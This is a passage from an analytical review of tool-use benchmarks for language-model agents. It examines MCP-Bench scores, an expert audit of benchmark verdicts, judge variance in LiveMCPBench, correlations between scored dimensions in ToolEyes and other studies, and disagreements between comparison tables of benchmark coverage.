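| Respect for dependencies | Judge | 0.221 | 0.405 | 0.592 | 0.649 |
| Parallel and efficient work | Judge | 0.141 | 0.272 | 0.359 | 0.339 |
| Overall | Both | 0.428 | 0.595 | 0.715 | 0.749 |

The separate scores are much more informative than the total. The published totals match an equal average of four groups: the three rule-based scores, task completion (fulfilment and support), tool use (tools and arguments) and planning (dependencies and efficiency). Even Llama 3.1 8B did well on the rule-based scores, which contribute 0.23 of its 0.428 total. It therefore earned more than half its total by writing calls that the software could accept, although by the judge's rating it fulfilled only about a quarter of what the tasks required.

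Wang and colleagues conclude that planning separates strong models from weak ones most clearly, but their table doesn't support this well. Between Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5, the average planning score rises by 0.31, tool use by 0.43 and task completion by 0.47. The largest single difference is in how well the tool results support the answer. Planning scores are low for every model, largely because none did well on efficiency. GPT-5 averaged 79 calls per task and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 156.

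MCP-Bench doesn't measure intent comprehension separately. Its vague requests require this skill, but a model that misreads one loses marks for fulfilment, tools and planning together, and there is no user to answer clarifying questions. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model can recognise that it needs no tool, because every task needs several. It only partly evaluates answers. The judge considers whether a reply is complete, supported and relevant, but relevance has no score of its own, and a summary of the trajectory may omit the exact figure that the model misreported.

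The ranking may also be biased towards OpenAI's models. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the tasks, analysed the dependencies and judged the results, and the three highest-ranked models all came from OpenAI. They may have been the best of the 20 models, but a second judge from another company would make the ranking more convincing.

### An audit of 496 verdicts

All of these results depend on the official verdict being right. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (July 2026). They ran a model on each of four benchmarks, and three expert annotators read the full trajectories and decided whether each task had succeeded. The experts disagreed with the official verdict in 92 of 496 cases (18.5%).

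| Benchmark | How it scores | Model | Tasks | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, retail | Database and required information | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge checks claims | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Syntax trees and state checks | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge writes and applies criteria | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

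Vaghasiya and colleagues give the direction of the errors only for τ²-Bench. In eight of the 11 cases, the benchmark failed an attempt that the experts accepted, and in three it passed one that they rejected. If the experts were right, all 11 verdicts were wrong, but the official score was too low by only five tasks out of 112, or about 4.5 percentage points, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

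One correct attempt was marked as failed because the reference answer was wrong. A customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent made all the right changes and reported a total of $708 (402 + 306). The check required the answer to contain "1628", a total that includes the reservations the customer was cancelling.

An example in the other direction is less clear. A customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred them to a human without returning anything. The benchmark passed the agent because the database was supposed to stay unchanged. Vaghasiya and colleagues count this as a reward for doing nothing. However, if the reference contains no return, the benchmark's designers may have thought the shop's policy ruled one out. The experts judged whether the user's goal had been achieved, while τ²-Bench also requires the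 agent to refuse what the policy forbids.

The same issue affects BFCL. In a sample of 50 multi-turn tasks, 20 of the 25 official failures were mismatches between the final and expected states. In some, the model's actions were incomplete. In others, they differed from the reference only in punctuation or in a field irrelevant to the request. In still others, the benchmark stopped the task before the model could correct itself. The first two kinds are easy to classify. The third is harder because BFCL deliberately fails a model for a mistake it would have repaired later, a choice that could reasonably be defended.

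### The same test 23 times

*LiveMCPBench* (2025) has 95 everyday tasks and a much larger set of servers than earlier MCP benchmarks. In its default setup, an LLM writes a list of key points for the task and then judges the attempt against them. It writes a new list every time, so it can judge two identical attempts by different criteria.

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the whole benchmark 23 times with the same setup. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The best run had 18 more successes than the worst.

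If each of the 95 tasks had the same independent 69.4% chance of passing, the standard deviation of the run scores would be about 4.7 points, and 23 runs would typically span about 18 points, close to the actual spread of 18.9. Normally we would expect less variation than that, because a model should pass easy tasks nearly every time and fail hard ones nearly every time. Either many individual verdicts changed from run to run, or something affected whole runs at once.

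The experiment can't show how much of this variation comes from the judge, since the tested model also acted differently each time. Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that scoring the same trajectories repeatedly would isolate the judge's effect. They used the default judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which is weaker than the one the benchmark's designers recommended. Whatever the cause, a single run is a poor basis for a ranking. If two models both varied this much, they would need to be about 15 points apart for one run each to distinguish them reliably.

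### How far to trust the audit

The 18.5% rate shouldn't be applied to tool-use benchmarks in general, because each benchmark was run with only one model, and another model might trigger different faults. For example, MiniMax-M2.7 might often add harmless punctuation that BFCL rejects. The difference between τ²-Bench and the others may also be partly due to the use of a different model.

The choice of tasks is another weakness. The audit covered all 95 tasks in LiveMCPBench and nearly all the retail tasks in τ²-Bench, but only 89 of MCP-Atlas's 1,000 tasks and 200 of the thousands in BFCL. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't explain how they picked the tasks, and at one point they describe the human review as covering "each flagged instance". If they chose tasks that already looked suspicious, the true error rates could be much lower. A smaller doubt is that the paper lists its example about flights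 as a retail task.

The review took 89 hours of annotators' time, about 11 minutes per task. If all three annotators read every trajectory, each spent less than four minutes per task, which seems short for a long conversation with policies to check. The paper also doesn't report how often they agreed before resolving their disagreements.

Finally, some of the researchers work for CoreThink AI, which has its own system for tool calling, and the paper introduces a rival benchmark called Tool-Veritas. Tool-Veritas's software must find the required changes before a judge can consider anything else. The experts agreed with the benchmark's verdicts in 401 of 420 cases (95.5%). In the other 19, it failed attempts that the experts would have passed. That is a good result, but Vaghasiya and colleagues warn that the tasks and models were different, so it isn't a controlled comparison with the other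 four.

Despite these limits, the general finding is believable because others had already found similar faults. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) at Amazon rechecked the original τ-bench. One reference solution exchanged a product for an identical one, which the shop's policy forbids. Another gave a passenger a 150-dollar certificate for a delay without first changing or cancelling the reservation, as the airline's policy requires. Princeton University's HAL project lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks on its page about the test, *Benchmark*, and offers a cleaned version with the other 26.

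Sierra had corrected many of these errors before the audit appeared. Barres dates the release of τ³-Bench to 18 March 2026, and *tau2 bench*, the project's documentation, lists more than 75 fixes. These fixes removed wrong actions from the references, clarified ambiguous instructions and repaired impossible tasks. Sierra credited Amazon's work in particular, along with suggestions from users, including several from Anthropic. The audit names τ²-Bench, not τ³-Bench, so some of its 11 disagreements may concern tasks that Sierra has since repaired.

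Repairing faulty tasks can raise a benchmark's scores a lot without changing the ranking much. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points, but the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.958 between the old and new orders. If tool-use benchmarks behave the same way, a faulty reference weakens the claim that a model can do 70% of a job more than the claim that it does the job better than another model. The random variation in LiveMCPBench harms rankings more, because it can favour a different model in every run.

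### The case for and against whole-task scores

The best argument for scoring the outcome is that it measures whether the user got what they wanted. Sierra checks whether a dispute is open or a card is frozen, and gives no credit for a convincing conversation. This keeps fluent but false answers, like those that misled Gurram's annotators, from raising the score. It also allows the model to reach the outcome in any way.

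Cuadron and colleagues provide some evidence that the exact steps a model takes often don't matter. They compared the number of actions in each τ-bench attempt with the number in a successful one, and separated actions that change something, such as cancelling a booking, from those that only look something up. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing look-up cut them by 19%. The first figure is high partly by definition, because τ-bench decides success by comparing databases, and an extra cancellation nearly always alters the database. The second figure suggests that a benchmark that penalised every unnecessary look-up would mostly be penalising harmless checks.

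But an outcome check is only as good as its definition of success. It can reward a lucky guess, as in the example of the two shirts, and it can miss damage that nobody thought to check for. It also discards most of the evidence, since Toolathlon scores about 20 rounds of decisions as a single pass or fail. With only 108 such results per run, small differences between models are hard to detect.

Vaghasiya and colleagues recommend reporting three results for every attempt: whether the model called the right tools, whether it completed the task, and whether the outcome passed the check. For the customer with the cancelled flights, the report would have shown correct calls, a completed task and a failed check, so readers would have known to look at the "1628".

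## Whether the dimensions can be told apart

Separate scores for intent comprehension, planning and tool selection give no more information than a single score if every model that does better on one also does better on the others to the same degree. In ToolEyes, Ye and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the scores for intent comprehension and planning, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is no linear relation. Tool selection also had correlations above 0.7 with other dimensions.

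Ye and colleagues took the 0.97 correlation to mean that models which understand what users want also plan well. That may be true, but it could also come from how GPT-4 rated the models or from the choice of models.

### What the correlation of 0.97 could mean

Intent comprehension and planning may be one ability, at least in simple tasks. A model that misinterprets a request will plan for the wrong goal. In the gold-and-shares request, a model that has identified the goal as one current total in yuan has almost worked out which prices and rates to look up.

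Another explanation is that both scores depend on the model's written thoughts, so clear and detailed prose could raise both. Judges do mix up criteria in this way. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), GPT-4o's ratings for correctness, completeness and style largely followed one common factor across 12,000 judgements. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 models as essay graders and found a halo effect, meaning that a general impression of an essay influenced the marks for its separate qualities. Asking for each mark in a separate call halved the effect. ToolEyes already uses a separate prompt for each rating, but the judge still sees the same thoughts. Human judges might not solve the problem either, because Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the halo effect was stronger in models than in trained human graders.

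The correlation could also come from comparing very unequal models. ToolEyes tested only ten, but a standard approximation still puts the margin of error for 0.97 at roughly 0.87 to 0.99. The wide spread of the models' overall scores is a bigger problem. They ran from 5.29% to 70.31%, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. Suppose each dimension score is a model's general level plus an independent deviation, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The correlation between two dimensions would then be 20² / (20² + 3.5²) ≈ 0.97. Among models whose general levels had a standard deviation of only 4 points, the same deviations would give 4² / (4² + 3.5²) ≈ 0.57. The abilities would be just as distinct in both groups, but easier to tell apart in the second.

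Another table in the ToolEyes paper helps to choose between these explanations. For nine models, it gives the share of requests on which the model's rating at least equalled GPT-4's. These are five of them:

| Model | Intent comprehension | Planning (validity) | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA-2-7B-v2 | 46.3% | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Text-davinci-003 | 43.2% | 33.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 40.3% | 34.0% | 48.4% |
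| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 18.9% | 19.1% | 13.4% |
| ToolLLaMA-2-7B-v1 | 10.7% | 11.8% | 35.6% |

Across all nine models, intent comprehension has a correlation of 0.97 with planning but only 0.49 with answer quality. Differences in general strength should affect all three scores, so they can't fully explain why intent comprehension is so much more strongly correlated with planning. The table also suggests that the identical judge instructions printed for intent comprehension and answer quality are a copying error. If GPT-4 had used the same instructions for both, ToolLLaMA-2-7B-v1 would be unlikely to have scored 10.7% on one and 35.6% on the other.

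That leaves a shared ability and shared text, and the ToolEyes data can't separate them. Testing models of similar strength wouldn't be enough, because when scores differ little between models, random variation can easily hide the pattern. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks with LLM judges, found that differences between ten leading models accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of four sets of questions.

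### Seven operations in banking conversations

A study from October 2026 scores what models do throughout a conversation instead of how they write about it. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, examined 1,451 trajectories from the banking tasks of τ²-Bench. The trajectories come from 15 model services in eight families, with 96 or 97 for each service. Guo and colleagues divide the agent's work into seven operations:

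| Operation | What the agent has to do | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation | Keep to the user's goal and conditions | 62.6 | 81.1 |
| State tracking | Take in new information and tool results | 62.7 | 82.7 |
| Planning | Put the steps in a workable order | 65.2 | 84.3 |
| Action selection | Choose a permitted action with the right arguments | 34.0 | 59.6 |
| Progress monitoring | Know what is done, pending, failed or blocked | 53.0 | 83.3 |
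| Recovery | Correct an earlier error and keep it corrected | 36.4 | 69.4 |
| Termination | Continue, stop or hand over at the right time | 30.0 | 49.7 |

An automatic annotator writes a "task contract" with the goal, the conditions, the required actions and the acceptable end states, then checks the trajectory against it. An operation scores 0 if the agent failed or omitted a requirement, 0.5 if it partly met a requirement without failing, and 1 if it fully met the requirement. The software averages these scores within each trajectory and then across trajectories, on a scale from 0 to 100. It leaves out operations that had no chance to occur, such as recovery when there was no error.

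The published scores allow a comparison with ToolEyes. Across the 15 services, scores for goal interpretation and planning correlate at about 0.87, and those for progress monitoring and termination at about 0.95. Planning and recovery correlate at only about 0.53. GPT-5.5 has the second-highest planning score (84.1) but the second-lowest recovery score (37.9), a difference that an overall average would not show.

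The low correlation for recovery doesn't prove that recovery is a separate ability, because an unreliable score also correlates poorly with other scores. Guo and colleagues compared each service's operation scores with those predicted from its general benchmark results, separately for two groups of tasks. For progress monitoring, the services that did better than predicted on one group mostly did so on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.80, but for recovery the correlation was only 0.01. Recovery scores therefore seem to depend heavily on which errors occur in a particular set of tasks.

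### Predicting success from the operation scores

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the operation scores help to predict how well a service does on the banking tasks overall. They left out one model family at a time, fitted a formula to the other families and used it to predict the results of the missing one. Their measure of predictive skill compares the errors with those of a simple guess, the average result of the families used for fitting:

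skill = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared errors of the simple guess)

The skill is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than the guess. If the guess was always 10 points off and the formula always 5, the skill would be 1 − 25/100 = 0.75.

| Basis of the prediction | Predictive skill | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the other families | 0 | 8.46 points |
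| General benchmarks | 0.382 | 6.91 points |
| Operation scores | 0.702 | 4.83 points |
| Both | 0.733 | 4.63 points |

The general benchmarks cover abilities such as knowledge, reasoning and use of long texts. They evidently miss much of what matters in a banking conversation, and it isn't clear that they add anything to the operation scores. The figures in the table were calculated with one fixed setting for how strongly the formula resists fitting accidental patterns. When Guo and colleagues instead let the procedure choose this setting from the training families alone, the average error was 4.84 points with only the operation scores and 6.07 with the general benchmarks included.

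The link between the operation scores and the outcome is also unsurprising, because both come from the same trajectories. An agent that blocks the wrong card loses marks for action selection and usually fails the task for the same reason. The annotator didn't see the final result, but it received information about how the conversation ended. A stronger test would use operation scores from one set of tasks to predict success on another. The study covers only banking, and no independent human annotators checked the labels. The annotation software accepted 1,439 trajectories automatically, and an AI assistant decided the other 12.

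Even a fair prediction test wouldn't show that there are seven distinct operations, since a single average of the seven scores might predict success just as well. Guo and colleagues don't report that comparison. Some of their results suggest that the seven scores share a large common factor. All three Claude services did better than predicted on every operation, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than predicted on every one.

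Restoring saved conversations, changing one detail and letting the model continue came closer to testing cause and effect. Most of these edits made no difference on average. Correcting the name of a tool led to success in one repetition but not in another. Correcting a written plan had no effect, but that edit left the agent's next tool call as it was, so the result is weak evidence on whether a better plan would have helped.

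### Disturbing one stage at a time

The cause of a failure is easier to identify when researchers introduce it themselves. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026), released in August, disturbs one stage at a time in tasks that models completed 97.9% of the time on average without disturbance. The benchmark has 48 tasks and 16 tools that always return the same results. Fourteen kinds of disturbance at three strengths, plus some undisturbed runs, make 2,208 cases for each of seven models, or 15,456 in all.

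| What they disturbed | Example | Success | Most common original error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names and descriptions | An opaque code replaces the tool's name | 91.8% | Wrong tool (89.1%) |
| The user's request | The user mentions a distracting second goal | 77.3% | Wrong tool (89.9%) |
| The running of the tool | The tool times out after part of the result | 68.8% | Runtime failure (97.6%) |
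| The tool's result | An important field is missing | 45.5% | Wrong argument (91.7%) |

Disturbing the tool results lowered success the most for all seven models, partly because some of the tasks became almost impossible. When Zheng and colleagues removed information from the results, average success was only 14.2%. A human annotator checked 60 of these cases and could recover at least part of the answer in all of the lightly disturbed ones, but in only 35% of the most heavily disturbed ones. Excluding cases with removed information, average success with disturbed results would be about 56%, still the lowest of the four. But the ranking also depends on how strong the researchers made each disturbance, so it doesn't show that reading results is generally the weakest part of tool use.

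The type of error is a poor guide to the ability that failed, as the last column of the table shows. Models mainly chose the wrong tool both when requests were confusing and when tool names were. Someone who saw only the wrong call couldn't tell whether the model had misunderstood the user or the tool. "Wrong argument" is also a broad label here, because it includes taking the wrong value from a result after the call.

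### When a wrong tool looks like a wrong argument

ToolRobustBench has a procedure for tracing an error to its earliest source. Suppose that, in the gold request, the metals tool and the share-price tool are named "service-17" and "service-18" and have vague descriptions. The model tries to look up the price of gold but picks service-18, which takes a company's stock symbol, and enters "GOLD".

1. The software compares the call with the reference, which has "XAU" and "USD". In this example, it first records a wrong argument.
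2. It looks up which errors the disturbance could cause. Disturbed tool names should lead to a wrong tool, and a wrong argument is a permitted consequence.
3. It goes back to the choice of tool, finds that it was wrong and records this as the original error.

If the model had chosen the metals tool and entered "XAG" for silver, the wrong argument would be the first error. The distinction matters to developers because better instructions for filling in arguments wouldn't help a model that had picked the wrong tool.

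A small experiment by Zheng and colleagues supports this. They gave GPT-5.4 mini 30 tasks with disturbed requests, where many apparent argument errors came from choosing the wrong tool. The model completed 21 tasks both with and without instructions to reason about the arguments step by step. On 30 tasks with disturbed tool names, showing it clear alternative names raised the number completed from 21 to 30. That gain is less impressive than it looks because the clear names largely undid the disturbance.

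The researchers also checked 98 failures to see whether correcting the original error would have been enough. It would have been in 71 cases, but in 48 of those the model had made only one error, so correcting it was bound to be enough. The 28 cases in which one error had apparently caused another are more informative, and the correction would have worked in 23 of them. It would have worked in none of the 22 cases with several independent errors.

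The procedure's main weakness is that it depends on knowing where the disturbance was. This is clearest in the failures where the researchers disturbed the running of the tool. The visible error differed from the original one in 63.8% of these failures, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that earlier mistakes in choosing tools or arguments had surfaced late. But the procedure identified a runtime failure as the original error in 97.6% of the cases, so it must have attributed most of the other visible errors to the runtime disturbance rather than to an earlier choice by the model. In an ordinary failed task, nobody knows in advance what went wrong, so the procedure would have much less information to use.

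Combining disturbances gives some idea of whether the stages fail independently. Across five pairs of disturbances at medium strength, success averaged 44.8%. When the disturbances were applied separately, success averaged 62.1% for the harder one in each pair and about 88.7% for the easier one. If their effects were independent, success under both would be roughly 0.621 × 0.887 ≈ 55%, so combining them did extra harm. At the highest strength, the same estimate gives 21%, close to the actual 20.0%. These estimates are rough because they multiply averages, but they suggest that the stages interact only modestly.

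### Errors that pass from one step to the next

In longer tasks, an early error can lower every later score. In Gurram's experiment, a wrong argument in the first tool call, such as Manchester instead of London, raised the share of wrong answers from 26.3% to 71.0% among attempts in which every tool call ran without an error message.

Of the attempts that succeeded without the change, 286 failed with it. In 157 of these, the model never repeated the call with the right argument. In 152 of those 157, the model had originally written the right argument, and the experiment had replaced it. A benchmark that checked only the calls that ran would have counted these as errors in argument filling, although the model's failure was not noticing that the result was for the wrong city.

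Gurram had earlier tried to divide this effect into stages but withdrew the analysis because two of its measures were faulty. One counted an error as having affected the model's work only if the final answer was also wrong, so every error it counted seemed to reach the final answer. The other was meant to measure how often models rejected bad input, but it mostly measured whether they called a tool at all. Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared to reject 95% of the errors because it called almost no tools.

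Comparing versions of the same task avoids some of these problems. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) classifies failures by their symptoms but looks for their causes separately, using control versions of each task, including one in which the tools do nothing. If a model answers correctly in that version and fails only when the tools run, something added by running them must cause the failure.

### Can a model find the first mistake?

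The alternative to controlled disturbances is to label the steps of ordinary trajectories. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can do this. Human experts labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories from four benchmarks, including BFCL and τ²-Bench. A step gets +1 if it moves the task forward, 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Once an agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. Two experts labelled each trajectory and agreed on 89.1% of the steps.

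Fan and colleagues then gave 20 models the same task. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, in its thinking mode, did best, matching the experts on 81.6% of the steps, but marking every step as correct would already match about 63%. Models tended to score steps too high, especially those that deserved a 0.

To trace a failure to its source, a labeller has to find the first mistake. Gemini was correct on 65.8% of trajectories, including those where it rightly found no mistake. The models' accuracy at this fell by 11 to 22 points on the longest quarter of trajectories. These results are a reason for caution about the automatic labels in Guo and colleagues' study, although that study used different labels and gave its annotator a task contract to work from.

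The share of correct steps can also mislead. Qwen3-4B, the weakest of the five models that produced the trajectories, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. It often abandoned difficult tasks early, before making more mistakes.

Even perfect labels of this kind wouldn't separate the dimensions, because they mark where an attempt went wrong but not which ability failed. Annotators would also have to record whether the first mistake was in understanding the request, planning, choosing a tool, filling in an argument or reading a result. People would need to label enough trajectories this way to show how far an automatic labeller can be trusted.

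Tests that control the model's input, as T-Eval does by supplying the correct earlier steps, currently give clearer evidence on whether the dimensions can be told apart. But such tests leave out much of what makes a full task difficult, and ToolRobustBench has no tasks that require planning several calls that depend on one another.

A better test would disturb one stage at a time in longer tasks and record how every score changes. Scores for later stages would often fall too, since a model that chooses the wrong tool usually gets the wrong data. But altering the result of a model's last tool call shouldn't lower its score for choosing that tool, and making tool names vaguer shouldn't lower its score for a plan it wrote before seeing them. If those scores fell anyway, they would be measuring something other than the abilities they are named after.

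## Which benchmarks cover which dimensions, and why few cover all

A benchmark can help distinguish the dimensions only if it reports more than one. Two research teams have published tables of which benchmarks cover which parts of tool use. Ye and colleagues compare nine earlier benchmarks with ToolEyes on its five dimensions. Qu and colleagues divide tool use into four stages, from task planning to response generation, and classify 17 general benchmarks by the stages they cover. By their count, 16 cover tool selection, but only five cover response generation and three cover all four stages.

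### Two tables that disagree about planning

Both teams rate eight of the same earlier benchmarks by stage. *API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 314 dialogues with 73 tools. *ToolAlpaca* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) trained small models on simulated examples of tool use and tested them on unfamiliar tools. The other six include APIBench, which has 1,645 interfaces for AI models, and two unrelated benchmarks called ToolBench, which are identified here by their number of tools.

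| Benchmark | Ticks from Ye and colleagues | Stages in Qu and colleagues | Same verdict on planning | Same verdict on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIBench | Intent, selection | Selection, calling | Yes | Yes |
| ToolBench (232 tools) | Intent, selection | Selection, calling | Yes | Yes |
| ToolAlpaca | Intent, planning, selection, answers | Selection, calling, answers | No | Yes |
| ToolBench (16,464 tools) | Intent, selection, answers | Planning, selection, calling, answers | No | Yes |
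| API-Bank | Intent, planning, selection, answers | Planning, selection, calling, answers | Yes | Yes |
| MetaTool | Intent, selection | Planning, selection | No | Yes |
| TaskBench | Intent, planning, selection | Planning, selection, calling | Yes | Yes |
| T-Eval | Format, selection, answers | Planning, selection, calling | No | No |

The teams agree that all eight benchmarks cover tool selection, and they agree about answers in seven cases. On planning they agree in only four. Even that overstates the agreement, because two people who ticked boxes at random would often give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

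κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Ye and colleagues marked three of the eight benchmarks as covering planning, and Qu and colleagues marked five. If each group had chosen that many at random, they would have agreed on (3/8 × 5/8) + (5/8 × 3/8) ≈ 47% of the benchmarks on average. They agreed on 50%, so kappa is about 0.06. The same calculation for answers gives 0.75.

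With only eight cases, changing a single verdict in either table could move kappa for planning to anywhere between about −0.25 and 0.33. The figure is therefore rough, but it gives no reason to rely on either table to tell whether a benchmark covers planning.

Different definitions explain some of the disagreement. Qu and colleagues count the decision whether to use a tool as planning, which would explain their verdict on MetaTool. They also list the pass rate of the larger ToolBench as a measure of planning, although it scores the whole task. Their planning stage covers intent as well, but if intent and planning were merged in ToolEyes' table, the teams would still agree in only four cases, and kappa would fall to about −0.23.

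Ye and colleagues' ratings of T-Eval are harder to explain. They marked it as not covering planning, although one of its six sub-tests is called "plan". They also marked it as covering answers, although none of the sub-tests requires a reply to the user.

People can agree about planning when they have criteria to follow. Three annotators used ToolEyes' written criteria to check GPT-4's ratings, and their kappa was 0.96 for planning validity and 0.93 for planning integrity, but only 0.81 for intent comprehension. The two research teams had no shared criteria for when to give a benchmark a tick.

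API-Bank is the only one of the eight benchmarks that both teams credit with covering planning, tool selection and answers. However, Ye and colleagues mark it as not covering format alignment.

### What a tick means for API-Bank and ToolAlpaca

Li and colleagues surveyed more than 500 potential users and concluded that models need to be able to call tools, find them and plan a series of calls. They tested these abilities under three conditions. In the simplest, the prompt describes the available tools and the model has to call the right one. In the next, the model has to find each tool by sending keywords to a search tool, which returns the closest match. In the hardest, the user makes one complex request, and the model has to find and call several tools in turn.

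A call counts as correct if it makes the same database query or change as the annotators' call and returns the same result. The reply gets a ROUGE-L score for how closely its wording matches a stored reply.

| Condition | Dialogues | Correct calls, GPT-3.5 | Correct calls, GPT-4 | ROUGE-L, GPT-3.5 | ROUGE-L, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 214 | 59.4% | 63.7% | 0.460 | 0.369 |
| Find and call | 50 | 38.5% | 37.0% | 0.376 | 0.351 |
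| Plan, find and call | 50 | 22.0% | 70.0% | 0.381 | 0.481 |
| Total | 314 | 47.2% | 60.2% | 0.427 | 0.391 |

None of these scores measures planning by itself, though Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 excels at it. If each condition only added an ability to the previous one, scores should fall from row to row, as they do for GPT-3.5. But GPT-4's score rises by 33 points when the tasks also require planning. Having to plan is unlikely to have made the tasks easier, so the conditions must differ in other ways. One difference is that the prompt for the planning condition contains a worked example of searching for a tool and then calling it, which may have helped. Failed searches caused 68% of GPT-4's errors overall. Another 18% were calls that the software couldn't read, because GPT-4 sometimes made several at once, contrary to its instructions.

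API-Bank scores answers separately, but not very well. GPT-4 made correct calls more often than GPT-3.5, yet its replies had a lower ROUGE-L score overall. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference reply, which may itself be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a financial analyst's monthly salary after tax, and the reply, based on a salary of $100,000, is "$70,000", which looks like an annual figure. If the stored reply contains the same figure, a model that correctly divided by 12 would lose marks.

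No score measures intent comprehension, though some dialogues require it. In one, the assistant has to ask for a username and password before it can set a reminder. If a model misunderstood the user, the error would appear only as a wrong call.

ToolAlpaca's ticks for intent and planning are even less justified. Tang and colleagues tested models on 100 tasks with ten simulated tools and 114 tasks with 11 real ones. GPT-4 compared each attempt with a human annotator's solution and gave three verdicts. An attempt passed on "procedure" if it used suitable actions and correct arguments with no redundant steps. It passed on "response" if the reply satisfied the user, and on "overall" if it passed both. People also judged the attempts with simulated tools.

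| Model | Procedure | Response | Overall | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77% | 85% | 75% | 79% |
| ToolAlpaca-13B | 70% | 73% | 70% | 75% |
| ToolAlpaca-7B | 63% | 69% | 60% | 73% |
| Vicuna-13B | 17% | 31% | 16% | 25% |

Judging procedure separately from response is useful because a satisfactory reply can follow a faulty procedure. Vicuna-13B gave a satisfactory reply in 31% of the tasks, but it both did so and followed a correct procedure in only 16%, so nearly half of its satisfactory replies came from a faulty procedure. However, the procedure verdict can't separate planning from tool selection, because an unnecessary step, a wrong tool and a wrong argument all lead to the same failing verdict. So when Ye and colleagues mark ToolAlpaca as covering planning, this can mean only that its tasks require some planning.

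### Comparison tables and their makers

ToolEyes is the only benchmark with a tick in every row of Ye and colleagues' table. Besides the five dimensions, the rows cover realistic scenarios, hand-written requests, multi-step reasoning and automatic evaluation. In a separate table by Li and colleagues, API-Bank is the only benchmark with every tick.

Some of the entries about rival benchmarks are wrong. Ye and colleagues marked ToolAlpaca and API-Bank as lacking automatic evaluation, although GPT-4 judged the attempts in ToolAlpaca and software calculated the scores in API-Bank. They also marked API-Bank as lacking hand-written requests, although Li and colleagues recruited computer science students to write its test dialogues. Li and colleagues marked ToolAlpaca as lacking tasks with several calls, but 1,426 of its 3,938 training examples have more than one call.

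Li and colleagues also write that API-Bank has the most domains and APIs of the benchmarks in their table, but the table lists 2,138 APIs for API-Bank and 16,464 for ToolBench. Those 2,138 APIs and API-Bank's 1,000 domains come from its training data, while its test covers 73 tools in eight domains.

This bias can be unintentional. Designers usually build a benchmark to fill gaps they have noticed in earlier ones, and it is natural to list those gaps as the rows of a comparison table. Their own benchmark will then get every tick, even if they rate the others fairly. Such a table still shows what the designers cared about, but readers should check any cross against the other benchmark's own paper.

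Surveys aren't subject to this incentive, but they contain mistakes too. Hu and colleagues mark ToolEyes as having no executable tools, although its tools are real and return actual data. Qu and colleagues write that WTU-Eval, which tests how well models decide whether to use tools, covers planning and selection, but their table lists only planning. They also put the number of tools in ToolAlpaca's training data (426) in the same column as the number in API-Bank's test (73).

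The tables by Li and colleagues and by Qu and colleagues agree on planning for all five benchmarks that both rate. This gives Qu and colleagues' survey some support, although they cite Li and colleagues' paper, API-Bank, and may have relied on it.

### Twenty benchmarks under one rule

The next table applies a single rule to 20 benchmarks from 2023 to 2026.

- Scored: the main results include a number for this dimension, apart from the result for the whole task.
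- Required: an error of this kind can lower some score, but the dimension has no number of its own.
- Absent: an error of this kind can't lower any score, because the benchmark supplies that part or ignores it.

A whole-task score doesn't count as a score for any dimension, even if it depends on the final answer. Labels that explain only failed attempts don't count either. Tool selection includes the arguments, as in ToolEyes.

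| Benchmark | Year | Format | Intent | Planning | Selection | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-Bank | 2023 | Required | Required | Required | Scored | Scored |
| ToolAlpaca | 2023 | Required | Required | Required | Scored | Scored |
| ToolQA | 2023 | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| ToolBench (16,464 tools) | 2023 | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
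| MetaTool | 2023 | Absent | Required | Required | Scored | Absent |
| TaskBench | 2023 | Required | Required | Scored | Scored | Absent |
| T-Eval | 2023 | Scored | Required | Scored | Scored | Absent |
| ToolEyes | 2024 | Scored | Scored | Scored | Scored | Scored |
| UltraTool | 2024 | Required | Required | Scored | Scored | Absent |
| ToolSandbox | 2024 | Required | Required | Required | Scored | Required |
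| BFCL, version 4 | 2025 | Scored | Required | Required | Scored | Required |
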